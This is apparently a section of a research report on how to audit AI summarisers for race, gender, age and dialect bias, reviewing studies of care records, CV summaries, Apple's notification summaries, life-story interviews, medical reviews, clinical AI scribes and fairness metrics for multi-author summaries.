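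A worse summary harms someone called Lakisha equally whatever the cause, but the result may not apply to Black people with other names. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites a study by Tonneau and colleagues of 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects. The size and even the direction of the apparent bias depended on the cue.

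Using many names for each group reduces this problem, and changing one marker at a time can help separate the causes. One version of the *EQUITRIAGE* test kept the name Keisha but changed female to male. Another changed Keisha to Aaliyah, also a Black woman's name, so any difference reflected the model's sensitivity to names within one group.

Even a perfect swap only shows how changing the group markers affects the summary. People from different groups may also write differently or have different things written about them, and a matched pair deliberately removes those differences.

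### Care records in London

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested whether a person's gender affects summaries of their care records. The source texts were "pen portraits", in which social workers describe an older person's needs at the time of an assessment. They came from one London council's records from 2010 to 2020. Rickman used portraits of 200 to 500 words and removed those that wouldn't describe a comparable situation after swapping the person's gender, such as any that mentioned domestic violence.

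Llama 3 first copied each portrait, correcting spelling and punctuation, and then changed the gender in the clean copy, so that both versions had the same corrections. "Mrs Jones is an older lady" became "Mr Jones is an older gentleman". Rickman discarded pairs that differed in the number of sentences or words per sentence, not counting gendered words. This check would catch most additions and omissions, but could miss cases where Llama 3 replaced one word with another.

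This left 617 pairs, of which 361 were originally about women. Four models summarised each version at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. The models were Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, both from 2024, and BART and T5, both from 2019.

Rickman tested three sentiment classifiers on the sources and rejected one because it scored the male and female versions differently. The other two, Regard and SiEBERT, both rated Gemma's summaries as more negative about men. But the two classifiers' scores had a correlation of only 0.09, so they were evidently measuring different things. Rickman also made lists of words for four themes and counted how often they appeared in the summaries. These counts are easier to interpret than the sentiment scores.

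| Theme | Gemma: women | Gemma: men | Llama 3: women | Llama 3: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used 5% more physical health words and 8% more mental health words for men than for women. These differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but they were not large. Across 3,702 summaries for each gender, the men's had about one extra physical health word for every five or six summaries.

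The wording differed more between men and women. Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. Of its 19 uses of "disabled", 18 were for men. It used "despite" 753 times for women and 478 times for men, often in sentences about how well a woman was managing. In one pair of summaries, the man was "unable to access the community", while the woman could manage her daily activities "despite her mobility issues and memory problems".

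Some of the women's summaries also left out specific conditions. One man went to hospital after a fall and was treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19. In the summary of the female version, these became "subsequent health complications". To check whether Gemma had instead invented conditions for men, Rickman searched all the summaries for any of 54 medical terms that did not appear in the source. The search found only 18 cases across the four models, 11 of them in summaries about women, so omission is the better explanation.

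Part of the difference may come from how Gemma begins a summary. It often opened women's summaries by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and men's by describing the person ("Mr Smith has care needs"). The word "text" appeared 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men. Describing the document takes up space, especially in the shortest summaries, and may leave less room for diagnoses. The study doesn't explain why gender would affect the opening, and leaving out a woman's conditions is just as harmful if the opening is the cause.

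The significance tests for the themes assume that words are independent, but words in the same summary are not, so the p-values are only approximate. Still, chance is an unlikely explanation, because Rickman found the same pattern in about 400 synthetic care notes.

Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure, and the estimates are precise. On SiEBERT's scale from 0 to 1, Gemma's summaries were 0.042 more positive about women. The 95% interval for Llama 3, calculated here from Rickman's results, runs from about −0.014 to 0.003, which rules out a gap as large as Gemma's. But Rickman notes that other researchers found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content, so the result may not apply to other kinds of text.

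Averages can also miss rare but serious differences. BART's summary for one woman said that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", but the man's summary had no such sentence. BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, which is not a significant difference. Even one such sentence could influence a care professional, as Rickman argues, but a single pair can't establish that BART generally treats women this way, because any small change to the text might have had the same effect.

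### CV summaries

Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, audited summaries of CVs, which recruiters may read instead of the CVs. They had a language model, Command-R, write 525 CVs for 22 professions, and added 1,175 from a public collection. They made four versions of each CV, one each for a Black woman, a white woman, a Black man and a white man. The surname was always Williams, and the first names came from lists of 100 per group, based on North Carolina voter registrations.

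For the generated CVs, the researchers also made versions with awards, volunteering and clubs that matched the person's group. For example, Latoya Williams volunteered at Black Girls Code and Heather Williams at Girls Who Code. This makes the person's race clearer, as it might be in a real CV, but the two CVs are no longer a strict matched pair because they describe different activities. Faithful summaries of them could therefore differ too.

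The six models were GPT-4o, Command-R, Mixtral 8x7B, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. They summarised each CV and the candidate's suitability for a particular job in 100 or 200 words, in the first or third person, and at two temperatures. They wrote every summary five times. The researchers scored the summaries on five automated measures:

- reading ease, from the length of sentences and words
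- reading time, from the number of characters
- polarity, or how positive the language is
- subjectivity, or how much of the text is opinion
- regard, or how favourably the text presents the person

For each measure and combination of settings, a paired t-test compared the average scores of two groups. The researchers' main result is the share of these tests that found a significant difference after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction:

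violation rate = significant t-tests ÷ all t-tests

Six models, five measures, four comparisons between groups and eight combinations of settings gave 960 tests. Each model had 80 tests for race and 80 for gender.

For gender, the violation rate was zero or close to zero for every model. For race, every model except Command-R had some violations. Mixtral 8x7B had the most, with an average of 16.76%, or about 13 of its 80 tests. Across all conditions, the highest rates were about 20% for race and 3% for gender. Results for the public CVs were similar.

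Seshadri and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that, in the worst case, roughly 20% of candidates could be "depicted in less preferable ways" because of race. The 20% is a share of tests, and each test concerns an average over hundreds of CVs, so a significant result could come from a tiny change in every summary or a large change in a few. The violation rate also counts differences in favour of either group, so it doesn't show whose summaries were better.

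The tests are also not independent, because all five scores come from the same summaries. If Mixtral wrote slightly longer summaries for one group, reading time could differ significantly in several settings, and each difference would count towards the rate.

The result for gender implies that average differences on these measures are small. If each test used all 525 generated CVs, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation before correction. But the measures could miss a stereotype, because a summary that calls a woman "supportive" might have the same length, reading ease and polarity as one that calls a man "decisive".

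The researchers also tested models that rank CVs for a job, this time comparing names within the same group. Replacing one white woman's name with another pushed CVs out of the top results about as often as changing the race or gender did. They didn't run this test on the summaries. Random effects of individual names should mostly cancel out in an average, but the racial differences could still partly reflect class or how familiar the names are.

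### Apple's notification summaries

Apple Intelligence automatically summarises notifications, messages and emails, using a model with about three billion parameters that runs on the user's Apple device. The non-profit AI Forensics tested this model through Apple's interface for app developers. Its *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) reports "systemic bias" in the results.

The ethnicity test was the part of the audit closest to a matched-pair design. According to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, the researchers wrote 200 fictional news stories that stated the main character's ethnicity, made four versions of each, and had the model summarise every version ten times.

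| Ethnicity in the story | Summaries that mention it |
|---|---|
| White | 53% |
| Black | 64% |
| Hispanic | 86% |
| Asian | 89% |

The gaps for Hispanic and Asian people are far too large to be chance. Even if ten summaries of the same version gave no more information than one, the 11-point gap between Black and white people would still be significant at the 5% level. Every story stated the person's ethnicity, so the test measured only whether the model kept it, not whether the model assumes that people are white, which is how AppleInsider's *Apple's AI summaries include racial, gender biases if the query is vague* describes the result. AI Forensics is concerned that the summaries present being white as normal and other ethnicities as noteworthy.

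The researchers also had the model summarise 200 real BBC headlines. It kept women's first names in 80% of summaries and men's in 69%. The summaries more often called men by surname alone, which some research links to higher perceived status. Unless the researchers swapped the names, the difference could partly reflect how well known the people were.

Other tests used texts about two people in which a later statement could refer to either. In more than 70,000 scenarios, the two people had different professions and the statement used an ambiguous pronoun. Apple's model linked the pronoun to one of them in 77% of its summaries, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes, such as "she" for a nurse and "he" for a surgeon. Random choices would have matched the stereotype about half the time. Across all the summaries, about 52% contained a stereotyped choice and 25% contained the opposite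 choice.

Another 900 scenarios covered characteristics such as disability, religion and sexual orientation. In one, the text did not specify which of two clients had tested positive, but the summary attributed the result to the gay client. Apple's model made an unsupported link like this in 15% of cases, and 72% of those links followed a stereotype.

Google's Gemma3-1B, which is about a third of the size, made unsupported links in only 6% of the same scenarios, and 59% of those links followed a stereotype. Assuming one summary per scenario, Apple's model made about 97 stereotyped links and Gemma made about 32. Gemma clearly made fewer unsupported links, but it is uncertain whether they were also less likely to be stereotyped. It made only about 54 of them, so the difference between its 59% and Apple's 72% could be due to chance.

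The main objection to the audit, and its biggest flaw according to AppleInsider, is that the researchers wrote the messages to be ambiguous. AI Forensics acknowledges that its scenarios are "synthetic constructions" and that real messages may contain fewer ambiguous pronouns. In a real conversation, earlier messages and the reader's own knowledge would often make the meaning clear.

In reply to the objection, AppleInsider also says that hundreds of millions of devices use these summaries, so even a rare error could affect many people. This is plausible, but nobody can estimate how many without knowing how often real messages are ambiguous in this way. The comparison with Gemma is a better reply because it shows that a small model can preserve more of the ambiguity. The objection also doesn't apply to the ethnicity test, where the text was clear, although real messages probably state people's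 ethnicity less often than the stories did.

Neither AI Forensics' project page nor the two news reports include a response from Apple. Apple had already published a general commitment to "avoid perpetuating stereotypes and systemic biases across our AI tools and models". It had also suspended summaries for news apps after the BBC complained about false ones, but this didn't affect summaries of messages. Apple has since introduced a new on-device model of about the same size, and the audit's figures may not apply to it.

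### Harm and readers' decisions

The audits use different definitions of harm. Rickman found more negative language about men but considers women the disadvantaged group, because councils allocate care according to need and a man who sounds more ill may receive more care. In a CV summary, the same language would harm the man. Seshadri and colleagues count any consistent difference, regardless of which group it favours. AI Forensics holds that stating someone's ethnicity, even accurately, can be harmful if the model does so more often for some groups than for others.

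An auditor can't tell from a sentiment score or word count which group is worse off without knowing how people will use the summary. The unsupported links in Apple's summaries are the easiest findings to judge, because a false claim about who tested positive is an error however the summary is used.

None of the three audits tested whether the differences change a reader's decision. Rickman argues that descriptions that emphasise men's needs could lead to faster or more generous care, and that a later in-person assessment would probably not remove the effect completely. The concern is reasonable, but no care manager in the study made decisions from the summaries.

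Seshadri and colleagues asked six recruitment professionals to choose between CV summaries in 200 pairs. The paired summaries differed in whether they included figures, whether they covered only work experience, and whether they emphasised the candidate's own contribution or the team's, but not in the candidate's race or gender. Four of the six professionals preferred summaries with figures, for example, and one preferred those without. All five automated measures detected differences between the paired summaries. This suggests that the measures respond to differences that recruiters care about, but not that the racial differences were large enough for a recruiter to notice.

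*Discrimination by LLMs* (Huijzer and Chen, 2025) comes closest to testing how summaries affect a decision. Huijzer and Chen used 70 short requests, such as loan or visa applications, each with arguments for and against, and varied the applicant's age, gender and background. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o summarise the requests in English and Dutch, then masked words in the summaries that revealed the applicant's group. A model then used the masked summary to decide whether to approve each request.

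When the models decided directly from the full requests, they favoured women, younger people and some backgrounds, particularly African-American. When they decided from the masked summaries, they showed little evidence of bias, except for age differences with GPT-3.5 in English. Their preferences therefore seem to have depended mostly on seeing the applicant's group, and much less on the summaries' content or wording.

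This is somewhat reassuring about short texts, but the reader was a model, and a person might respond differently to a phrase like "complex medical history". The requests also averaged only 120 words, so a summariser had much less to omit than it would from a care record covering decades.

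## Audits that compare real texts from different groups

To find out how well a summariser handles the ways different groups speak and write, which matched pairs can't show, an auditor has to collect real texts by or about people from each group, summarise them, and compare the groups' average quality scores.

Real texts matter most in audits of dialect bias. Researchers often imitate African American English by automatically converting standard English, but according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), this underestimates the effects of real dialect. The study used real African American English, and all six language models it tested tended to continue the texts in standard English.

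Real texts from different groups also differ in length, topic and difficulty, and any of these differences can look like bias in the summariser. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 24 studies, of which 22 found bias. Seven studies either didn't deal properly with such confounding factors or didn't make clear whether they had.

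### Adjusting for length and topic

Suppose an auditor summarises 100 texts from each of two groups.

| | Short texts | Average score | Long texts | Average score | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 0.90 | 20 | 0.70 | 0.860 |
| Group B | 30 | 0.90 | 70 | 0.65 | 0.725 |

The overall gap is 0.135. To see how much of it comes from length, the auditor can calculate what group A's average would be if its texts had the same mix of lengths as group B's:

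adjusted average for A = Σ_v P(v | B) · q(A, v) = 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.76

Here v is a type of text, P(v | B) is its share of group B's texts, and q(A, v) is group A's average score on texts of that type. The remaining gap is 0.035, so length accounts for 0.10 of the original 0.135 gap.

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method for programs that make yes-or-no predictions. The method compares each group with the whole population, weighted to match that group's mix. This is convenient when there are many groups, but it can make a gap look smaller. In the example, group B supplied 70 of the 90 long texts, so the population's average for long texts is mostly group B's own, and the remaining gap shrinks from 0.035 to 0.008.

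Matching works with individual texts. The auditor pairs each text from one group with a text from the other that has a similar length and topic, and discards texts without a partner. Regression keeps all the texts and estimates the gap and the other effects together:

score = a + b · group + c · log(length) + d · topic + error

The adjusted gap is b. Regression can handle more variables than matching, but its formula must be roughly right. Neither method works if the groups' texts barely overlap in characteristics such as length. For example, if all the long texts came from group B, there would be no data on how group A's long texts would have scored.

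Adjustment can also hide a real problem. Suppose a summariser handles long, digressive interviews badly because its developers trained it on very few, and one group gives more such interviews. Adjusting for length would make the gap disappear, although that group would still get worse summaries. Pfohl and colleagues give a similar warning about models that fit the data poorly. It is therefore best to report the gap before and after adjustment. An auditor studying the effect of dialect also shouldn't adjust for features of the dialect.

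### Two scores for X-ray reports

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in AI-Based Medical Text Generation*, compared summaries of real chest X-ray reports from a US hospital. They trained BART to turn a radiologist's detailed findings into a short conclusion. They used ROUGE to measure its word overlap with the radiologist's own conclusion, and a program called CheXpert to check whether the two conclusions agreed on 14 items, such as pneumonia and fractures.

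Summaries for women scored higher than those for men on both ROUGE and CheXpert. But summaries for Black patients and patients under 65 had higher ROUGE scores, while those for white patients and patients over 65 mostly had higher CheXpert scores. An auditor who used only one measure could therefore have reported racial bias in either direction, depending on which one they chose.

Differences between the reports may explain some of this. In a related task, writing reports directly from X-ray images, ROUGE was lower when the reference was longer (a correlation of −0.21), and CheXpert scores were higher when the patient had more findings (0.26). Older patients had slightly longer texts than younger ones (62.9 words against 60.2) and slightly more findings (5.13 against 5.01). Both differences fit the pattern. However, these correlations account for only 4% and 7% of the variation in scores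 between individual reports, so Chen and colleagues probably overstate the effect of length by calling it "a decisive factor" for ROUGE.

Adding male cases to match the number of female ones did not remove the imbalance. This is weak evidence about the cause, because 49% of the patients were already men. A better test would compare patients with equally long reports and the same findings.

### Life stories

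Subbiah and colleagues analysed 154 interviews, averaging about 3,000 words, in which people described their lives as the chapters of a book. The participants were 57% white and 43% Black, and 64% were women. The privacy agreement ruled out commercial models, so the researchers used three small open ones: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model summarised every interview five times.

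The researchers compared the summaries with the interviews instead of with reference summaries. They used the precision versions of ROUGE and BERTScore, which measure how much of the summary matches the interview, because a short summary can't cover most of a long interview.

Word overlap was similar for all four combinations of race and gender, but similarity of meaning, measured with BERTScore, differed between groups in ways that depended on the model. With Llama 3B, summaries of white men's texts scored higher than summaries of texts by Black men and Black women. With Llama 8B, they scored higher than summaries of white women's texts. With Qwen, summaries of Black men's texts scored lowest.

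These differences were statistically significant, but some could be false positives. If the proportion of men was similar among Black and white participants, there were only about 24 Black men. Comparing four groups in both directions also requires 12 one-sided tests for each score and model. Subbiah and colleagues note that many of the shifts they found are small and that some of the models may still be good enough to use.

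### Why the charts show 83% intervals

The study's charts use 83% confidence intervals so that readers can compare two groups by checking whether their intervals overlap. The usual 95% intervals are too wide for this. Suppose two groups' averages each have a standard error of σ. The difference between them is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds:

1.96 × √2 × σ = 2.77σ

Two 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the difference between their averages exceeds 2 × 1.96σ = 3.92σ. A difference of 3σ would be significant even though the intervals overlapped. For the intervals to separate at 2.77σ, the threshold for significance, each must extend 1.39σ either side of its average, which makes it an interval of about 83%.

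*Contrasting Diversity Values* tested this approach with simulations and found that 84% intervals usually came closest to matching a test at the 5% significance level. In one typical set of 10,000 comparisons, the 84% intervals overlapped 95.4% of the time and the 95% intervals 99.5% of the time.

The method is only approximate when the standard errors differ. If one is twice the other, two 83% intervals can fail to overlap even when the p-value is about 0.07. The method also applies to one pair of groups chosen in advance, but someone reading a chart of four groups may compare all six pairs. For a single group, an 83% interval misses the true average about 17% of the time.

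### Changes in emotion and themes

Subbiah and colleagues also measured whether summaries changed the emotional content of the interviews. They used word lists for themes such as family and work, and for how positive, excited or powerful the language was. They also used embeddings to estimate how warm and competent a person appeared. For each feature, they calculated the relative change:

change = 2(s − t) ÷ (|s| + |t|)

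Here t is the feature's score in the interview and s is its average score in the summaries. If family words made up 2% of the interview and 3% of the summaries, the change would be 0.4.

White men's stories became more positive than those of other groups, and their apparent competence rose most. Black men's apparent warmth increased in all three models. Summaries put more emphasis on work for Black women and on leisure for white women. Measuring the change removes some, but not all, of the differences between the interviews. For example, a story that is already cheerful has less room to become more positive.

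To avoid this problem, the researchers also added a sentence stating the person's race and gender to each interview and had the models summarise it again, so any consistent change came from that sentence. With the sentence added, all three models identified self-awareness or personal growth as a theme less often in Black men's stories. Llama 8B identified hard work more often for white men and less often for white women.

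Without the added sentence, the models found faith more often in Black participants' stories. This may reflect a real difference between the groups rather than a stereotype, since 71% of Black participants described themselves as very spiritual, compared with 26% of white participants.

### The psychologists' reading

Three psychology researchers (a PhD student and two undergraduates) read eight of the interviews in full and rated the summaries on a four-point scale. They rated summaries of women's stories as more accurate than those of men's stories for all three models. The results for race varied by model. Summaries of White people's stories scored higher for accuracy with Llama 8B (3.33 against 2.92), those of Black people's stories scored higher with Llama 3B (2.88 against 2.54), and the two groups scored the same with Qwen.

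The raters saw racial stereotypes only in summaries about Black people, and saw gender stereotypes more often in summaries about men. But the numbers are tiny. Llama 8B's average of 0.21 for racial stereotypes about Black people seems to come from only two ratings, and Llama 3B's 0.08 from one, so they are very weak evidence for the researchers' suggestion that larger models may be more biased.

Their written comments are more informative. The summaries often left out or played down the most painful events. Summaries of one woman's interview consistently omitted her brother's death, and another woman's detailed account of being molested as a child was missing from hers. The researchers suggest that safety training may have taught the models to avoid such subjects. If so, the summaries would be worst for people who have suffered most, which could create a disparity between groups even if the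 models took no account of race or gender.

### Age groups in medical reviews

*LLMs Do Not See Age* compared summaries of medical research on children, adults and older adults. Its dataset, DemogSummary, contains 44 published systematic reviews, which collect and assess the existing studies on a question. Fourteen are about adults and 15 about each of the other groups, and together they cover about 1,200 studies. Three models had to write an abstract for each review from the abstracts of all its studies.

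The researchers then compared the descriptions of age in each summary with those in the published review's abstract, counting close matches in meaning. Their Demographic Salience Score (DSS) combines three quantities:

- retention: the share of the published abstract's age descriptions that appear in the summary
- unsupported content: the share of the summary's age descriptions that don't match any in the published abstract
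- excess length: how far the summary exceeds a length limit, as a fraction of that limit

With the weights used in the study, the formula is:

DSS = max(0, retention − unsupported content − excess length)

The last column of the table applies this formula to the published averages.

| Age group | Model | Retention | Unsupported | Excess length | Published DSS | Recalculated DSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
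| Children | GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Children | Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Children | Longformer | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Adults | GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Adults | Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.78 | 0.74 | 1.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Adults | Longformer | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Older adults | GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
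| Older adults | Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Older adults | Longformer | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

Three published scores don't match the formula, but this doesn't change the general pattern. Qwen's score of zero for children is partly due to a penalty for long summaries. Its summaries kept 97% of the age descriptions and would have scored 0.39 without the penalty.

The study concludes that models preserve age information worst for adults. Longformer's results support this, since it retained less than half of the descriptions for adults and over 90% for the other groups. GPT-4.1 Nano's scores are much closer together, and with about 15 reviews per group the differences could be chance. The study's significance tests compare the models within each age group and don't test for differences between the groups. The reviews also cover different medical topics, and abstracts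 may describe adults' ages less clearly because adults are the usual subjects of medical research.

Using the published abstract as the reference can also lead researchers to count correct details as hallucinations. A summary of studies on helping young adults to stop smoking mentioned prisoners, and the researchers counted this as a hallucination because the review's abstract did not mention them. The detail would be correct if one of the studies took place in a prison.

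The researchers also tried telling the models which age group the studies concerned, but this didn't consistently help. For example, GPT-4.1 Nano's retention for adults fell from 0.81 to 0.62. Qwen's score for unsupported content about children rose to 2.06. A share can't exceed 1, so this suggests that the calculation differed from the published definition.

BERTScore would have revealed almost none of these differences. It stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 for every model and age group.

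### Who writes the references and rates the summaries

A quality score can also depend on the people involved in the evaluation. Jørgensen and Søgaard (2021), in *Evaluation of Summarization Systems across Gender, Age, and Race*, tested this with 975 Wikipedia biographies and two extractive programs, TextRank (2004) and MatchSum (2020). On a standard news benchmark, MatchSum's ROUGE-1 score is 0.11 higher than TextRank's.

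In the first experiment, online workers made reference summaries by choosing the three most important sentences of a biography. The researchers scored MatchSum's summaries against each group's references.

| Reference writers | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.436 | 0.347 |
| White women | 0.418 | 0.338 |
| Other women | 0.371 | 0.291 |
| Other men | 0.347 | 0.254 |

The difference between the top and bottom rows, 0.089 on ROUGE-1, is almost as large as MatchSum's advantage over TextRank on the news benchmark. But most biographies received only one human summary, so the groups mostly summarised different biographies, and some of the gap may come from differences between the biographies.

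In the second experiment, workers chose between the two programs' summaries. Most groups preferred MatchSum, but women under 30 chose TextRank 48% of the time and MatchSum 45%. Black participants under 30 chose TextRank by 49% to 43%. Jørgensen and Søgaard describe both preferences as significant. Judging by the study's size, younger women probably gave about 300 ratings, too few to show that they preferred TextRank. The difference between them and women aged 30 and over, who chose MatchSum by 57% to 38%, is much more convincing. A developer's choice of program could therefore depend on the age of the women surveyed.

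Differences like these can distort an audit if different people write the references for each group's texts or rate each group's summaries. Using the same mix of writers and raters for every group avoids this.

### Biased automated scores

Automated metrics can also show gender bias. *BERTScore is Unfair* (2022) used the reference "The CEO helped the nurse because the nurse needed help" and replaced the second "the nurse" with a pronoun. BERTScore gave the version with "she" 73 out of 100 and the version with "he" 53, although the reference doesn't state the nurse's gender. Across 396 such pairs, the two versions' scores differed by an average of 7 to 21 points on five metrics based on pretrained models, and by less than 1.3 points on five based on word overlap. The researchers rescaled each metric's scores to fill the range from 0 to 100, so the differences in the original scores are smaller.

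Masking pronouns would remove this bias, but dialect is harder to mask. Most evidence on how automated scores treat dialect comes from tasks other than summarisation. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models, which developers train to predict which of two responses people will prefer. The models' predictions matched people's preferences about 4% less often on average for texts in African American Language than for texts in mainstream white English, and the models often scored the mainstream version higher. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that language-model judges performed consistently worse in African languages than in European ones, especially on cultural subjects.

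A judge that marks down dialect makes a fair summariser look biased. A judge can also hide a real disparity if it misinterprets a dialect phrase in the same way as the summariser, because it will then give the wrong summary full marks.

This creates a second possible explanation for the life-story results. Subbiah and colleagues attribute the lower BERTScores for summaries of Black participants' interviews partly to language models handling mainstream white English better. But BERTScore also depends on a language model, so it may give an accurate summary in standard English a lower score when the interview is in dialect. Scoring human-written summaries of the same interviews would help separate these explanations. If the gap remained, BERTScore would be the more likely cause.

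For other audits, people who know the dialect can rate a sample of summaries from each group. The average difference between their ratings and the judge's gives an estimate of the scoring error for each group.

### Clinical notes from recorded consultations

AI scribes record medical consultations and turn them into clinical notes. They have to recognise speech before they can summarise it, which adds a step where groups can receive unequal treatment. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* cites an earlier study by Koenecke and colleagues in which speech recognition made twice as many errors for Black speakers. Gaps remain in recent voice models. In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026), gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% of spoken questions correctly for General American accents and 88.1% for Mandarin accents. For gemini-3.1-flash-live, the figures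 were 94.6% and 89.8%.

Speech recognition errors don't necessarily reach the note, because a language model can often work out the intended word. *Accents Still Confuse AI* found that two versions of the speech recogniser Whisper made more errors on clinical texts read by non-native English speakers, but GPT-4o could correct the transcripts well enough to recover the lost accuracy.

*AI-Generated Clinical Summaries* (Draper, Leake and colleagues, 2026) tested whether errors in AI-generated consultation notes vary with the speaker's accent. The study kept the wording of five consultations the same and changed the patient's or doctor's accent, mostly with synthetic voices. Errors did not differ significantly by the patient's accent (p = 0.85) or the doctor's (p = 0.98). But there were 70 consultations in total, according to *Clinical AI scribes face speech variability test*, a news report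 on the study. That is about five for each accent and role, too few to rule out moderate differences. Because the wording never changed, the study also couldn't detect problems with dialect grammar or vocabulary.

Another study found a possible disadvantage for non-native English speakers. Respiratory Therapy's *AI scribe tools inferior to human clinician notes* describes a study in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five standardised visits, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who had written them. The human notes scored higher in every case. TechTarget, reporting on what appears to be the same study, says the AI tools were less consistent than clinicians when there was background noise, when people wore masks, and when speakers weren't native English speakers. With only five visits, it would be hard to separate the effect of a speaker's accent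 from that of the medical case.

Consultations in more than one language have received less attention. *Beyond Time Saved* notes that most evaluations of AI scribes have involved mainly English-speaking patients and straightforward visits. In interviews for *Ambient scribe in general practice*, a Dutch trial by van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026), doctors said that summaries tended to be worse when patients switched between languages, but the trial didn't measure this difference. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* simulated English–Spanish visits in which the interpreter made mistakes, and found that the scribes copied mistakes into the notes. A patient who needs an interpreter could therefore get a worse note even from a scribe that summarises every conversation equally well.

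Comparisons of scribes' notes by patients' race are hard to find. Such an audit would need to separate errors in the transcript from errors in the summary. *Afrispeech-Dialog* (2025), which presents a collection of conversations in African-accented English, summarised both machine-made and human-made transcripts of medical conversations and compared the quality of the summaries. Applying the same design to each group of patients would show how much of any gap in quality comes from speech recognition.

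## Measuring how a summary represents groups of writers

Each care record, CV or life story gets its own summary, so an auditor can compare average summary quality between groups. When one summary combines reviews, posts or consultation replies by many writers, the auditor instead has to estimate how much of the summary comes from each group and decide how much should come from each.

### Counting selected tweets

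The first part is easy for extractive summaries, because every selected tweet has one author. Dash, Shandilya and colleagues (2019), in *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content*, ran eight extractive programs on three sets of tweets: 4,037 about the allergy drug Claritin, 2,120 about the 2016 US election and 488 about the MeToo movement. They checked the results against three definitions of fairness:

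- Equal representation: every group has the same number of tweets in the summary.
- Proportional representation: each group has the same share of the summary as of the source.
- No adverse impact: the program selects tweets from every group at a rate of at least 80% of the highest group's rate. US regulators use this rule to check whether employers' hiring is biased.

Men wrote 38% of the Claritin tweets. The program LexRank picked 34 tweets by women and 16 by men, so its summary represented the two groups neither equally nor in proportion to the tweets they wrote. It selected 1.36% of the women's tweets and 1.04% of the men's. The men's rate was 77% of the women's, below the 80% rule's threshold.

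Dash and colleagues found little difference in quality between the groups' tweets, so better writing probably doesn't explain why a program would favour one group. Claritin tweets by men contained 8.2 nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs on average, and those by women 8.6. The two groups' tweets also overlapped about equally with summaries made by people. But women reported serious side effects such as heart palpitations and men did not, so a summary that leaves out one group can lose information.

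Each program made a 50-tweet summary of each set, and 18 of the 24 summaries failed the 80% rule. Summaries this small would often fail even if the tweets were picked at random. By this report's calculation, random selection would fail nearly half the time on the Claritin and MeToo sets, and about 85% of the time on the election set, which has three groups and few neutral tweets. About 14 of 24 random summaries would therefore fail, so the study is only weak evidence that the programs systematically disfavoured any group. Someone who reads only one of these summaries still misses the views it leaves out, even if chance caused the omission.

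### Attributing new sentences

An abstractive summary might contain the sentence "Many users find Claritin effective, though some have found cheaper alternatives." This sentence could be based on dozens of tweets, so it can't be attributed to any one writer. In *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate each group's share of the summary by comparing the summary's text with what each group wrote.

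Human annotators can directly measure how much of a summary represents each group. They split the summary into the smallest statements that each express one fact, and credit each statement to the group whose text supports it. If both groups support a statement, each gets half the credit. In one annotated Claritin summary, the statement that many people find the drug effective counted half for each gender, while the statement about cheaper alternatives counted wholly for one. The totals were 6.5 and 1.5, or 81% and 19% of the summary.

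Zhang and colleagues automated the estimate in three ways. Word matching gives each word in the summary to every group that used it. The other two methods compare the whole summary with each group's text, using either BERTScore or BARTScore, which is based on how likely the BART model is to generate one text from another. A formula then turns the groups' scores, s, into shares of the summary:

p_summary(k) = exp(s_k ÷ T) ÷ Σ_j exp(s_j ÷ T)

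The setting T controls how much a small difference in scores changes the shares. If two groups' scores differ by 0.1, their shares are 52% and 48% when T is 1, but 73% and 27% when T is 0.1. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.1 because the resulting shares agreed well with the human annotations of Claritin summaries, with a correlation of about 0.91 for BARTScore. They had 20 annotated Claritin summaries, so the setting may suit other texts less well.

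The last step compares each group's share of the summary with its share of the words in the source. A summary is unfair if, for at least one group k:

p_summary(k) < 0.8 · p_source(k)

The Binary Unfair Rate (BUR) is the percentage of summaries that are unfair by this test. The Unfair Error Rate (UER) measures the size of the shortfalls, averaged over the r groups and then over all summaries:

UER = (1 ÷ r) · Σ_k max(0, p_source(k) − p_summary(k))

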